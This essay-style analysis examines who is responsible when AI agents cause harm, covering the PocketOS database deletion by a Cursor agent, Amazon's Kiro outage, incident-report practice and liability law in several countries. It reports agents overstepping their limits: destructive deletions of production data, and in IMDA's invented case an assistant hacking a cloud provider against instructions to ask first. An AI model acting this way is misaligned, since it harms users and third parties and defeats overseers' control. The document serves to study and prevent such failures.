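The case against Railway is the strongest. Customers who deleted a volume on its website had 48 hours to undo it. Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the same deletion made through the API took effect immediately and could not be undone. Somebody at Railway had therefore recognised the danger but protected only customers who used the website.

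Railway also had a warning. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), a post on Railway's support forum, a customer reports deleting the wrong production volume with the same command on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. The post doesn't show that the engineers responsible for the command knew about it. But Railway added the 48-hour delay within days of Crane's complaint, so it could probably have added it earlier.

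Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane says every Railway token has full powers and nothing warned him of this. Abdelwahab says customers could already create narrower tokens, limited to one project or even one environment, such as staging, but concedes that Railway "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". A narrower token might not have saved the database. The limits restrict where a token works but not what it can do there, so a token for managing production web addresses could perhaps still have deleted a production volume.

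Crane's position is weaker on backups. Railway stored each volume's backups inside that volume, and its documentation said that wiping the volume would delete them. Crane calls this "buried", but he also writes that some of his customers can't operate without PocketOS. A company whose customers depend on it that much has a duty to find out where its backups are.

Cursor's responsibility is harder to judge. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as describing guardrails that can stop destructive commands, and says that in December 2025 a Cursor employee publicly acknowledged a critical bug in one of its safeguards. If so, Cursor knew its safeguards could fail. But Crane doesn't say whether PocketOS had set the agent to ask before running commands. If it had, Cursor's product failed; otherwise, PocketOS had chosen to let the agent run them without asking.

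Crane left the model's responsibility for a later article, noting only that he had paid for the best model available. To determine that responsibility, investigators would need to know how often Anthropic had seen the model take drastic steps without being asked, and what Anthropic had told Cursor about them. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* that ABC News asked both companies for comment. According to The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds*, neither had made a public statement.

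### Why recovery took two days

Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied on X that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

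Railway had the data all along. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate offsite copies in case of disasters, but the deletion made the backups look unavailable on screen. Cooper told ABC News that his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane on Sunday. Crane confirmed the recovery in a post quoted by Tom's Hardware. The Deep Dive says that three months of data are still missing, but Railway says that PocketOS has all its data back.

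If Railway had restored the copies on Friday afternoon, most of the rental companies would hardly have noticed. Much of the harm therefore came from the two days when the people who knew about the offsite copies didn't help the customer who needed them. An investigation limited to why the agent deleted the volume would miss this. Investigators would also have to establish when Cooper learned how serious the problem was. Crane later said that Cooper stepped in "the moment he found out", which is hard to reconcile with Cooper's earlier reply. The timestamps on their messages should show what happened.

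Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a token that allowed any action, though he also mentioned the missing delay. He said the improvements he was discussing with Crane were in development before the deletion. That is to Railway's credit, but it also suggests Railway already knew what needed fixing.

### Amazon's cloud outage

A similar thing had happened four months earlier at Amazon, which has far more engineers than a small business like PocketOS and a formal process for learning from failures. In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending, went down for 13 hours. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, a Financial Times report (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), cites four people familiar with the matter who said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make certain changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate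 the environment". Employees said that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them. Changes like this normally need a second person's approval, but the engineers had not needed it.

Amazon blamed "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and denied that AI was the cause. It said the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

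Amazon is right that the permissions mattered, since Kiro couldn't have deleted the environment with narrower ones. But the outage also required Kiro's decision to delete it, and an engineer with the same permissions might have looked for a smaller repair.

The term "user error" also obscures the roles of several people. The engineer who used the permissions may not have been the one who configured them. Somebody else decided that Kiro should inherit its user's permissions, and somebody made it possible to skip the second approval. One senior employee told Rosner-Uddin that the outages were "entirely foreseeable". If so, investigators should ask who foresaw them and whom they told.

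Even the number of incidents is disputed. Rosner-Uddin reports a second one, and Amazon referred to "both instances" in its reply to him, adding that the second did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. Amazon later called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements can be true if the second incident happened outside AWS, but outsiders can't check because Amazon's review of the December outage is internal.

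### Did the new rules move control?

After the outage, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems. This could give people more control, because a second engineer may notice overly broad permissions before an agent uses them. But Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for agents, according to The Stack. If the second engineer sees that a colleague wants access but not that Kiro will use it, the rule mostly records a second approver and adds little control.

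Amazon may have introduced a stricter rule in March 2026, after its shopping site went down for nearly six hours. Dave Treadwell, who runs the technology behind the site, told staff in writing that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change, according to *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, another Financial Times report. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI. It says that only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code.

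*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop as its retail website* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that a document for the meeting about these outages originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, but someone deleted this beforehand. The deletion may have corrected a mistake or concealed a cause, so investigators should save drafts as well as logs, and ask whoever edited the drafts why they made the changes.

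Suppose a company adopts such a rule, and a senior engineer has six junior colleagues who each make five AI-assisted changes a day. At 20 minutes per change, reviewing all 30 would take ten hours. Unless the company reduces the number of changes or adds reviewers, the engineer will approve many of them unread and take the blame when one fails, as in Elish's moral crumple zone. The rule gives the engineer control only if they have time to read the changes and can refuse one even when that delays a release. Treadwell seems to have accepted some delay, since he wrote of adding "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site.

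Limiting what the agent can do is more reliable than adding a signature. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates faults in Kiro's own service. It started one investigation at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, produced a diagnosis in less than 14 minutes, and left the on-call engineer to decide what to do. 96.9% of the agent's actions only read information, and the team can restrict the rest. Such an agent can still be wrong, but a wrong diagnosis deletes nothing, and the engineer can reject it.

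### The people who are harder to find

The last person to approve a change is easy to find because the log records their name and the time of approval. The people who set permissions, deadlines and staffing appear in other records, such as access requests, project plans or budgets. They may have made their decisions years before the failure.

At Amazon, investigators could start with the company's target for AI use. Employees told Rosner-Uddin that the company wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and closely tracked whether they did. An engineer under that pressure may be more willing to let an agent fix a problem alone, although nobody has shown that this happened in December. In November 2026, *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook for an era when AI writes* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Amazon had revised its guidelines for engineers to emphasise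 results for customers over how much AI they use. Whatever the reason for the revision, it changes an incentive that sign-off rules leave in place.

Staffing deserves the same attention. Roytburg reports that Amazon laid off about 14,000 corporate employees, mostly middle managers, in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January. The first round came about two months before the Cost Explorer outage. No public evidence connects that round to the outage, but investigators with access to the company's records could check whether any of those managers had reviewed permissions and who took over that work.

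Investigators can trace a failed decision back to people by asking what would have made it easy for the last approver to say no. If more time would have helped, they look for whoever set the workload. If narrower permissions would have helped, they look for whoever granted the broad ones. They can stop when they reach someone who had the authority to change the condition and either knew about the danger or should have asked about it.

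Investigators can also identify too many causes. If a report lists forty contributing choices without ranking them, each person's share of the responsibility is so small that nobody has to answer for the failed decision.

### What an incident report must contain

Short descriptions in public incident databases can leave out important details. In the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary attributes the deletion to an agent "misinterpreting a routine task" but mentions neither the token nor Railway. A company that relied on this summary might change models and leave an equally powerful token in its files. The entry on the AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page is almost as short, but it includes the token's broad permissions and Railway's later repairs.

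A company's own report needs more than either. It should contain:

- a timeline that gives the source of every entry and marks the gaps
- the agent's actions, instructions, permissions and model version, with its own explanation labelled as unverified
- the harm to customers and other outsiders as well as to the company, and what made it last longer
- each important human choice, with the name of the person who made it, what they knew, what they could have done and what their duty was
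- the people who set the permissions, deadlines, workload and targets of whoever approved the last step
- earlier warnings and near misses, and who received them
- disagreements between the company's account and those of its vendors
- every planned change, with a person responsible for it, a deadline and a test.

Whoever writes the report should not work for anyone whose choices it examines. The writer should also record whether each planned change gives someone more time, information or power to prevent the next failure, or only adds a signature.

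The tests can be simple. For example, PocketOS could put invented bookings in a spare volume, leave an old token where an agent can find it, and see whether the agent can still delete the bookings permanently.

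## When the company must answer to outsiders

An investigation can show which people made a failure possible, but outsiders mostly want compensation, and they want it from the company. The retailer that never received its mixers can sue the appliance maker on its contract, but someone without a contract needs another legal route. In common-law countries such as England, Singapore, Canada and the United States, these are the main routes:

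| Route | What the outsider has to prove | Where the claim tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The company promised something and didn't do it | The outsider had no contract with the company |
| Negligent misstatement | The company owed the outsider care, carelessly gave false information, and the outsider reasonably relied on it and lost money | The company gave a clear warning, or had tested the agent well |
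| Negligence | The company owed the outsider care, fell below a reasonable standard, and so caused harm of a foreseeable type | Nobody was careless, or nobody could have foreseen such harm |
| Non-delegable duty | The company had a duty to protect this person that it can't pass on to anyone else | Few relationships create such a duty |

The outsider also has to connect the company with what the agent said or did. Lawyers call this attribution.

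### Why nobody can sue the agent

A legal person can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. People and companies are legal persons, but AI agents are not. In *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, Lavy, Munden and colleagues apply this rule to harm that AI causes without anyone intending it. They wrote the statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which is backed by Britain's Ministry of Justice and published it in July 2026. Courts don't have to follow the statement, but in *AI and liability* (2026), Mishcon de Reya expects judges to take it into account.

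Parliament could make some AI systems legal persons. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has raised this option in a discussion paper, which HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* mentions among recent guidance on AI. On its own, the change would do little for outsiders, because a supplier that won a case against the purchasing agent would have a judgment against software that owns nothing. Parliament would also have to make somebody fund or insure the agent, and it could require the company to do that without making the agent a legal person.

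### The gap an employee leaves

Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong someone else committed. If an employee carelessly hurts a customer while doing the job, the employer usually has to pay, even if it chose, trained and supervised that employee well.

The Taskforce concludes that nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system does. Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the doctrine requires another person to have done wrong, and an AI system isn't a person. An employer can still be vicariously liable if an employee acts wrongfully while using AI.

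Suppose a customer asks the appliance maker whether she can keep using a mixer with a cracked glass jug. A careless employee says yes, the jug shatters, and she cuts her hand. She only has to prove that the employee was careless and that this caused the injury. If the warranty agent gives the same answer and no employee sees it, she has to prove that the company itself was careless, for example in how it tested the agent, and the company holds the evidence for that. Replacing the employee with an agent therefore makes it harder for her to claim for the same injury.

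Non-delegable duties close this gap for some people. An employer has to provide a safe system of work for its employees, and a hospital has to protect its patients. The Taskforce added these duties to its final statement after a consultation. In its example, an NHS hospital trust uses another company's diagnostic tool, and a fault in the tool harms a patient. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the trust could be liable even if it took all reasonable steps to keep the patient safe. The trust could then seek a contribution from the developer. The customer with the cut hand probably can't rely on such a duty, because selling someone a mixer doesn't normally create one.

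She can still argue that the company was negligent in deploying the agent. It owed care to customers who asked about safety, and it fell below a reasonable standard if, for example, it never tested the agent on questions about broken glass. She also has to show that she would have stopped using the jug if the agent had told her to, and that this type of injury was foreseeable, which it plainly was. The Taskforce's examples of likely negligence by professionals who use AI, as listed by A&O Shearman, include failing to investigate a new system properly and failing to oversee its output. Courts could consider whether the appliance maker failed in similar ways.

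The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI system acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) places this conclusion in the Taskforce's discussion of causation, as a response to the argument that the system's own decision broke the link between the company's conduct and the harm. The customer would still have to prove carelessness, so the conclusion falls short of vicarious liability. Outside a few areas of strict liability, the Taskforce accepts that without fault "the risk of harm lies where it falls".

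The remaining gap is therefore harm that an agent causes even though the company took reasonable care. This gap is probably narrow in the cracked jug case, because any company that lets an agent answer safety questions should expect wrong answers and guard against them. It could be much wider for an agent that can use dozens of tools in combinations nobody has tested.

Courts have ways to help a claimant who can't see inside the company. If nobody can tell what happened because the company failed to keep records, a judge may draw conclusions against it, according to A&O Shearman. Experts can also rerun the agent with different instructions to see what would have prevented the harm. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) describes a rule under which, when several parties were careless, each may be liable for materially contributing to the damage, even if the damage would have happened without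 that party's mistake. The Taskforce sees no reason why this rule couldn't apply to AI.

Strangers who lose only money can rarely recover it through a negligence claim in the English courts unless the company had taken on some responsibility towards them, for example by giving them advice.

### The chatbot that spoke for Air Canada

Jake Moffatt wanted to fly to his grandmother's funeral. A chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could buy an ordinary ticket and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards. Another page of the site said he couldn't apply afterwards, and the airline refused to refund the difference. He took the airline to the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, which decides small claims.

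McCarthy Tétrault's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) explains why the tribunal held the airline liable. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because he was its customer. The chatbot's information was wrong, the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. He wouldn't have flown at the last minute if he had known he would have to pay full fare. Thompson's *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (2024) reports that the tribunal awarded him $650.88 in damages.

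Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the website, and the airline was responsible for the whole website. Air Canada also hadn't explained why customers should check one part of its site against another.

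That reasoning is convincing on attribution but much weaker on carelessness. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. McCarthy Tétrault suggests that the airline might have defended itself by showing how it had trained and tested the chatbot, since a wrong answer isn't necessarily a negligent one. The airline also seems not to have relied on any terms that disclaimed liability. A company with good test records and a prominent warning might win a similar case. If Moffatt could have shown that the chatbot's promise was a term of his ticket, he wouldn't have had to prove carelessness.

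The Taskforce reaches much the same conclusion about English law. A court is likely to treat a chatbot's statements as the company's own if the company presents the chatbot as speaking with the company's authority. A clear notice that nobody reviews the answers makes this less likely, but it also discourages customers from relying on them, which defeats much of the purpose of a customer service agent.

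Deceit is harder to prove than negligence, because the customer must show that someone knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. If no employee reads what the agent writes, the customer has to look for that person among those who set up the agent. A manager who told an AI sales agent to promise delivery dates, knowing that the warehouse couldn't meet them, could make the company liable for deceit without reading any of the agent's messages.

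### Google's summaries in Munich

A German court ruled against Google on a different legal basis, one that doesn't require carelessness. In January 2026, people who searched for a publishing house together with the German word for "scam" saw an AI-generated summary above the links. It began with "yes" and described the publisher as known for dishonest practices, such as luring customers into subscriptions and changing its name to avoid detection. Google's AI had confused the publisher with unrelated companies. One source the summary cited, a law firm's warning about another business, didn't mention the publisher.

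On 2 February the publisher and its subsidiary complained to Google. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to the address they had used, so they used its online form. A search on 10 February produced much the same text. On 24 February Google asked them for more information. Later summaries included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company, but by then the dispute was heading to court.

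On 28 May the regional court, LG München I (2026), issued a preliminary injunction forbidding Google to repeat most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. German law allows such an order against whoever causes an unlawful interference, whether or not they were at fault. Google argued that it was only helping people find what others had written, a service for which search engines have limited liability. The judges disagreed because the summary used its own words and structure and made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. They treated the AI's output as Google's own statement because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence how it worked.

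Google also argued that readers could check the links. The judges answered that people are liable for false statements even if others can look up the truth. They added that the summaries would be much less useful if everyone had to check every source, a point similar to the tribunal's reply to Air Canada. They were also concerned that the publisher would otherwise have nobody to sue, because the owners of the linked pages had never made the claims and Google would have had to act only on obvious violations.

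Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. The theory's reach is uncertain. Google intends to appeal, according to Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026). The judges also left open whether a company's duty to act begins only after someone complains, because these publishers had complained. Google both built the AI and showed its output to the public, whereas the appliance maker has much less influence over the model it rents. It does, however, choose to let that model write to customers in its name.

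An injunction stops false statements but doesn't compensate for lost sales. German law generally requires fault for damages, so the publisher would have to show that Google had been careless. The judges noted that Google had not checked the summary against its sources even after the complaints, which would be good evidence of carelessness.

### When two programs make a contract

Contracts are also difficult because some rules depend on what a party knew, and no person may have been watching when the software made the contract. If one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other knows it, the contract may not stand. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to apply this rule to 13 trades between computers.

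In April 2017 Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange, changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed most of the exchange's standing offers to buy and sell. Few offers were left, and the exchange's software calculated that two traders might be unable to repay what they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, from a trading company called B2C2 whose software had priced it at about 10 bitcoins per ether. The market rate was about 0.04. B2C2 received 3,092 bitcoins for ether worth about 12 bitcoins.

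Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, because the exchange's terms described completed orders as irreversible. Quoine argued that the traders had bought by mistake. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

The majority asked whether Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who had programmed its software, had known or should have known that only a mistaken buyer would accept such a price, and whether he had meant to exploit this. Boonen had set the price so that the software could keep running when it had too few offers to work from, and the trial judge found no sinister motive. The majority also thought the traders had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

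The dissenting judge would have asked whether every reasonable trader who knew what was happening would have seen it as a gross error. That test fits what most people would think of paying 250 times the market price, but it makes contracts less certain because a company can't know in advance which prices a court will find unreasonable.

The majority considered what Boonen knew when he wrote the program, but also what a programmer, or whoever runs the software, learns before a contract is made. A company that notices its software exploiting an error therefore can't let it continue. This gives a company some reason not to watch its agent too closely, because its employees won't know about errors they don't see. The court treats deliberately looking away as knowledge, but it would be hard to prove that a company cut its reviewers to avoid knowing rather than to save money.

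B2C2's software always gave the same output for the same input, and the judges relied on this. A purchasing agent built on a language model can accept an offer its programmer did not anticipate. If the appliance maker bought the agent, the programmer may also work for a vendor that has never heard of the appliance maker's suppliers. Karin Holt owns the agent, set its ranges and can stop it, so her knowledge seems more relevant than the programmer's, but no court has settled this.

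### Authority and electronic agents in American law

In American law, a human legal agent can commit a company to a contract through actual authority, which comes from what the company told the agent to do, or apparent authority, which comes from what the company led the outsider to believe. If the appliance maker has honoured $90,000 orders from Holt for years, it can't refuse the next one by producing an internal memo that limits her to $50,000. A company can also ratify an unauthorised contract by accepting it afterwards, for example by keeping the goods once it knows the facts.

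These rules don't apply directly to software. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, treats a computer program as a tool, not an agent. But companies have long had to honour contracts their computers made. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a federal appeals court held an insurer to a renewal its computer had issued. According to McCarthy Tétrault, the court reasoned that a computer follows its programmers' instructions, so "if the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault".

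Legislators later wrote the result into law. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing each action. Under the act, two such programs can make a contract even if nobody knew about it or read the terms. The official commentary discusses the possibility of programs that learn from experience, and leaves courts free to include them in the definition. A federal law, the E-SIGN Act, also upholds contracts made by electronic agents, as long as their actions are legally attributable to the company that would be bound.

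The model law also lets people undo some of their mistakes. Someone who types 100 instead of 10 on a website may be able to cancel if the site gave no chance to correct the error. The law doesn't give a company the same right when its agent makes the mistake.

The 1972 result fits AI agents better than the reasoning behind it, because nobody instructs an agent to misread a stock figure. A better reason to hold the company to the contract is that it chose to give the agent access to the ordering system and could have limited that access, while the supplier could do neither. Courts could also borrow the idea behind apparent authority and ask what the company had led the supplier to expect.

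### California and the regulators

Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault, so the law doesn't create strict liability. A company that wants to deny responsibility has to explain what its people did, such as how they tested the agent.

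Regulators can act even where no customer sues. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), tells businesses that "if an AI agent you use does something illegal, you are responsible". Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026) adds that a business is as responsible for an agent as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. This applies to enforcement by the CMA, whereas the Taskforce rejects vicarious liability for AI in private claims. The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, according to Ashurst's *Free agent?*. For an appliance maker with sales of £200 million, that would be up to £20 million, but a fine doesn't compensate customers.

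The Federal Trade Commission enforces the American ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which a company can break without intending to mislead anyone. Andrew Ferguson, who became its chairman in 2025, has distinguished between companies that deceive customers and companies that make tools others might misuse. As a commissioner in 2024, he supported a case against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it was as good as a human lawyer. He opposed a case against Rytr, whose software could write product reviews, because he didn't think a tool with lawful uses was illegal merely because someone might commit fraud with it. In December 2025 the commission cancelled its order against Rytr. Ferguson's distinction helps vendors more than deployers such as the appliance maker, which deals directly with the customers its warranty agent might mislead about their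 rights.

### Negligence or strict liability

None of this helps someone harmed by an agent that does something unforeseeable, even though everyone took reasonable care. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore, uses an invented case to examine this problem. It summarises the views of more than 20 lawyers, academics and officials, some of whom work for OpenAI, Google and Meta, and makes no specific recommendations.

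Alice asks her personal assistant agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. The agent needs her card details, which are in a document stored with a cloud provider that is down for maintenance. Alice has told the agent to ask before it takes any high-impact action, but she is asleep and the class may fill up, so it hacks into the provider's servers without asking. This prolongs the outage and exposes other people's documents, and some of those people become victims of identity theft.

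The victims would have trouble with nearly every step of a negligence claim. A court might find that the company selling the agent was too distantly connected to them to owe them a duty of care. The company may have tested the agent well, and the developer may have trained the model to follow instructions. Alice had given a sensible instruction, and apart from staying awake, it is hard to see what more she should have done. The agent wrote in its reasoning that it should ask her, but such reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

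The victims would also have to show that the harm was foreseeable. Generally, only the type of harm must be foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. In IMDA's example, a company with a trading agent may not foresee that it will steal from other users' accounts, but can foresee that it might cause financial losses. That is enough in many cases but may not be in Alice's, since few people would expect a booking assistant to cause a data breach. Some members of the group replied that everyone knows agents behave unpredictably, so companies that use them have accepted the risk. Others thought this too vague, because a company that foresees only "something unexpected" hasn't foreseen any particular type of harm.

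Strict liability would avoid most of these disputes. Victims would have to show that the agent had harmed them, and the law would specify which company must pay. That company could then recover what it could from others in the chain. Critics in the group feared that claims could become unlimited, since an agent's mistakes can spread widely. They also argued that companies would have less reason to be careful if the law treated careful and careless companies alike.

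The argument about care is the weaker one. Suppose a company expects its agent to cause $200,000 of harm a year, and $50,000 of testing would reduce this to $80,000. Under strict liability, the company would pay $130,000 with testing and $200,000 without, so it has good reason to test. Under negligence, it has the same reason only if victims can prove that it should have tested. Unlimited claims are a more serious concern, especially for small companies that can't pay or insure against them. The group discussed limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer cases, or capping the amount a company must pay.

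It also considered presumptions, under which a company would have to disprove fault once a victim had shown harm. This would help the customer with the cut hand, because the company has the test records and she doesn't. A presumption wouldn't help Alice's victims if the company could prove that it had been careful. Legislators still have to decide whether such victims bear their own losses or the companies that profit from agents pay for them. Himmelreich's argument about the choice to deploy a weapon supports making the companies pay, since they chose to use the agent and the victims had no say.

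The European Union's new product liability rules impose strict liability for defective software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The rules apply mainly to manufacturers, and individuals can claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data. A supplier that has lost profit because of another company's purchasing agent can't claim under them.

### A purchasing agent overspends

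Suppose a faulty update removes the appliance maker's limit of $20,000 per order. That night the purchasing agent misreads a stock of 4,000 motors as 400 and orders 4,500 more at the usual price of $20 each. An approved supplier in California accepts the $90,000 order in the morning and starts buying parts. Holt discovers the mistake two days later.

The appliance maker very probably has a contract. American law doesn't require anyone at the company to have read the order, and the supplier had filled earlier orders from the same agent without trouble. The internal limit makes no difference if the supplier didn't know about it. If Holt had told every supplier that the agent could spend at most $20,000 per order, the company would have a much better argument that the supplier couldn't reasonably rely on this order.

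The agent's mistake doesn't cancel the contract either, because the price was normal and the quantity was large but believable. If the agent had ordered 450,000 motors and a salesperson had noticed the error, the appliance maker could probably get out of the contract. If the supplier's own AI agent had accepted that order without anyone noticing, a court that followed *Quoine* would ask whether the person who programmed or ran the supplier's agent had meant to profit from such errors.

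The company may owe less than the full $90,000. If Holt cancels before the supplier has built the motors, the supplier can usually claim its lost profit and the costs it can't recover. With an expected profit of $13,500 and $8,000 spent on parts the supplier can't use elsewhere, the claim comes to $21,500. If Holt knows about the mistake and keeps the motors anyway, the company owes the full price. Whether the company can recover any of this from the agent's vendor depends on a separate contract.

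The supplier might have a claim even without an order. Suppose the agent had only written that the factory was down to its last 400 motors, and the supplier had paid $6,000 in overtime to prepare for an urgent order. The supplier could sue for negligent misstatement, as Moffatt did. It would have to show that it reasonably relied on the message and that the appliance maker had been careless, for example by never testing how well the agent read stock figures. In California, the appliance maker couldn't use the agent's autonomy as a defense.

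Another mixer manufacturer that can't get motors that month because the agent has bought them all would probably recover nothing. It has no contract with the appliance maker, nobody promised it anything, and it has lost only money.

Holt can reduce the risk before the next mistake. IMDA suggests that a company whose staff review an agent's purchases once a week could negotiate a contractual right to reverse them within that week. Suppliers may want a higher price in return, since they would have to wait a week before safely buying parts.

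## Sharing the loss with vendors and insurers

If the appliance maker has to pay for motors it didn't want, it will probably try to recover the money from the company that sold it the purchasing agent. That vendor may have built the agent on a model from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The appliance maker usually has a contract with the vendor but not with the developer, and how much it can recover depends mostly on that contract.

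### What vendors promise

Under standard terms for business software, the vendor usually supplies the service "as is" and doesn't promise that its output will be correct. If the agent misreads a stock figure, the vendor may not have broken any promise, in which case the appliance maker has no claim for breach of contract.

Vendors also exclude some losses and cap the rest. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms excluded liability for lost profits, revenue and data, and limited each side's liability to the fees the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI's terms for business customers that year had a similar cap.

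Both companies offered an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's loss. They would defend paying customers against claims that the service or its output infringed intellectual property. This helps if an agent copies a photographer's picture into a catalogue, but not if it orders too many motors. Customers also gave indemnities, for example against claims that arose because they broke Anthropic's acceptable use rules.

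For a company that has cut its staff, the most important contract term is the one on checking outputs. Both vendors left customers to judge whether an output suited their purpose, with human review where appropriate. If the appliance maker has dismissed the buyers who used to check orders, the vendor can argue that the loss happened because the appliance maker failed to check the output.

Large customers can negotiate better terms, such as a higher cap for certain failures or notice before the vendor changes the model. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) advises companies to settle who is responsible for safety-related updates and to make sure they can get information they may need to defend a claim. Small customers usually have to accept the standard terms, though courts sometimes refuse to enforce them. English judges can strike down an unreasonable cap in many standard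 contracts, and a business can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

### A $500,000 loss and a $60,000 cap

Suppose the vendor charges $60,000 a year for both the purchasing agent and the ordering system that enforces the agent's limits. A faulty update disables the limits over a long holiday weekend, and the agent orders far too many parts. The appliance maker cancels what it can but still owes its suppliers $320,000. It also loses $180,000 in profit because it has to postpone a new mixer, which brings the total loss to $500,000.

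The contract excludes lost profits, which leaves $320,000, and caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, or $60,000. The appliance maker bears at least the other $440,000, or 88% of the loss. To recover anything, it has to show that the vendor broke the contract despite the disclaimer.

The wording of the cap also matters. If the cap equals the fees paid in the previous 12 months and the update arrives three months into the contract, a customer that pays monthly can recover at most the $15,000 it has paid. If one cap covers all claims in a year, the customer may recover nothing for a second failure. Tripling the cap to $180,000 would help, but the appliance maker would still bear $320,000.

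A low cap also weakens the vendor's reason to test its updates. If $100,000 of extra testing would prevent this loss, the testing is worthwhile for the two companies together, but not for a vendor that can lose only $60,000. It may still be worthwhile for the vendor if the same update would harm many customers, or if the vendor fears losing them.

### Mobley v. Workday

A contract between a company and its vendor doesn't bind outsiders, so someone harmed by software can try to sue the vendor directly. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with software from Workday. According to *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), every employer rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

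American discrimination law mostly binds employers, and Workday would not have been Mobley's employer. But Title VII of the Civil Rights Act counts "any agent" of an employer as an employer, and the federal laws on age and disability discrimination have similar provisions. Mobley argues that employers made Workday their legal agent by delegating part of their hiring to it. Because he is arguing that the company is the agent, he doesn't have to show that a program can be one.

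In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed this theory to proceed. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, in which a practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), she rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But she found it plausible that customers had delegated to Workday the job of rejecting and advancing candidates. In her view, Workday's software took part in those decisions rather than just applying employers' criteria "in a rote way". A vendor whose database only stores applications would therefore be much harder to sue.

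A legal agent acts under the principal's control, but employers can't see how the software scores applicants, which weakens the theory. Chang replies that employers keep enough control if they can switch off features, override results or end the contract. Being able to override a particular rejection is better evidence of that control than being able to end the contract, which proves little because nearly every customer can do it and most suppliers aren't legal agents.

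In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants to join the age discrimination claim as a group. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In January 2026, according to HR Dive, Workday argued that the age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. In June, Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that the judge had refused to dismiss the claims.

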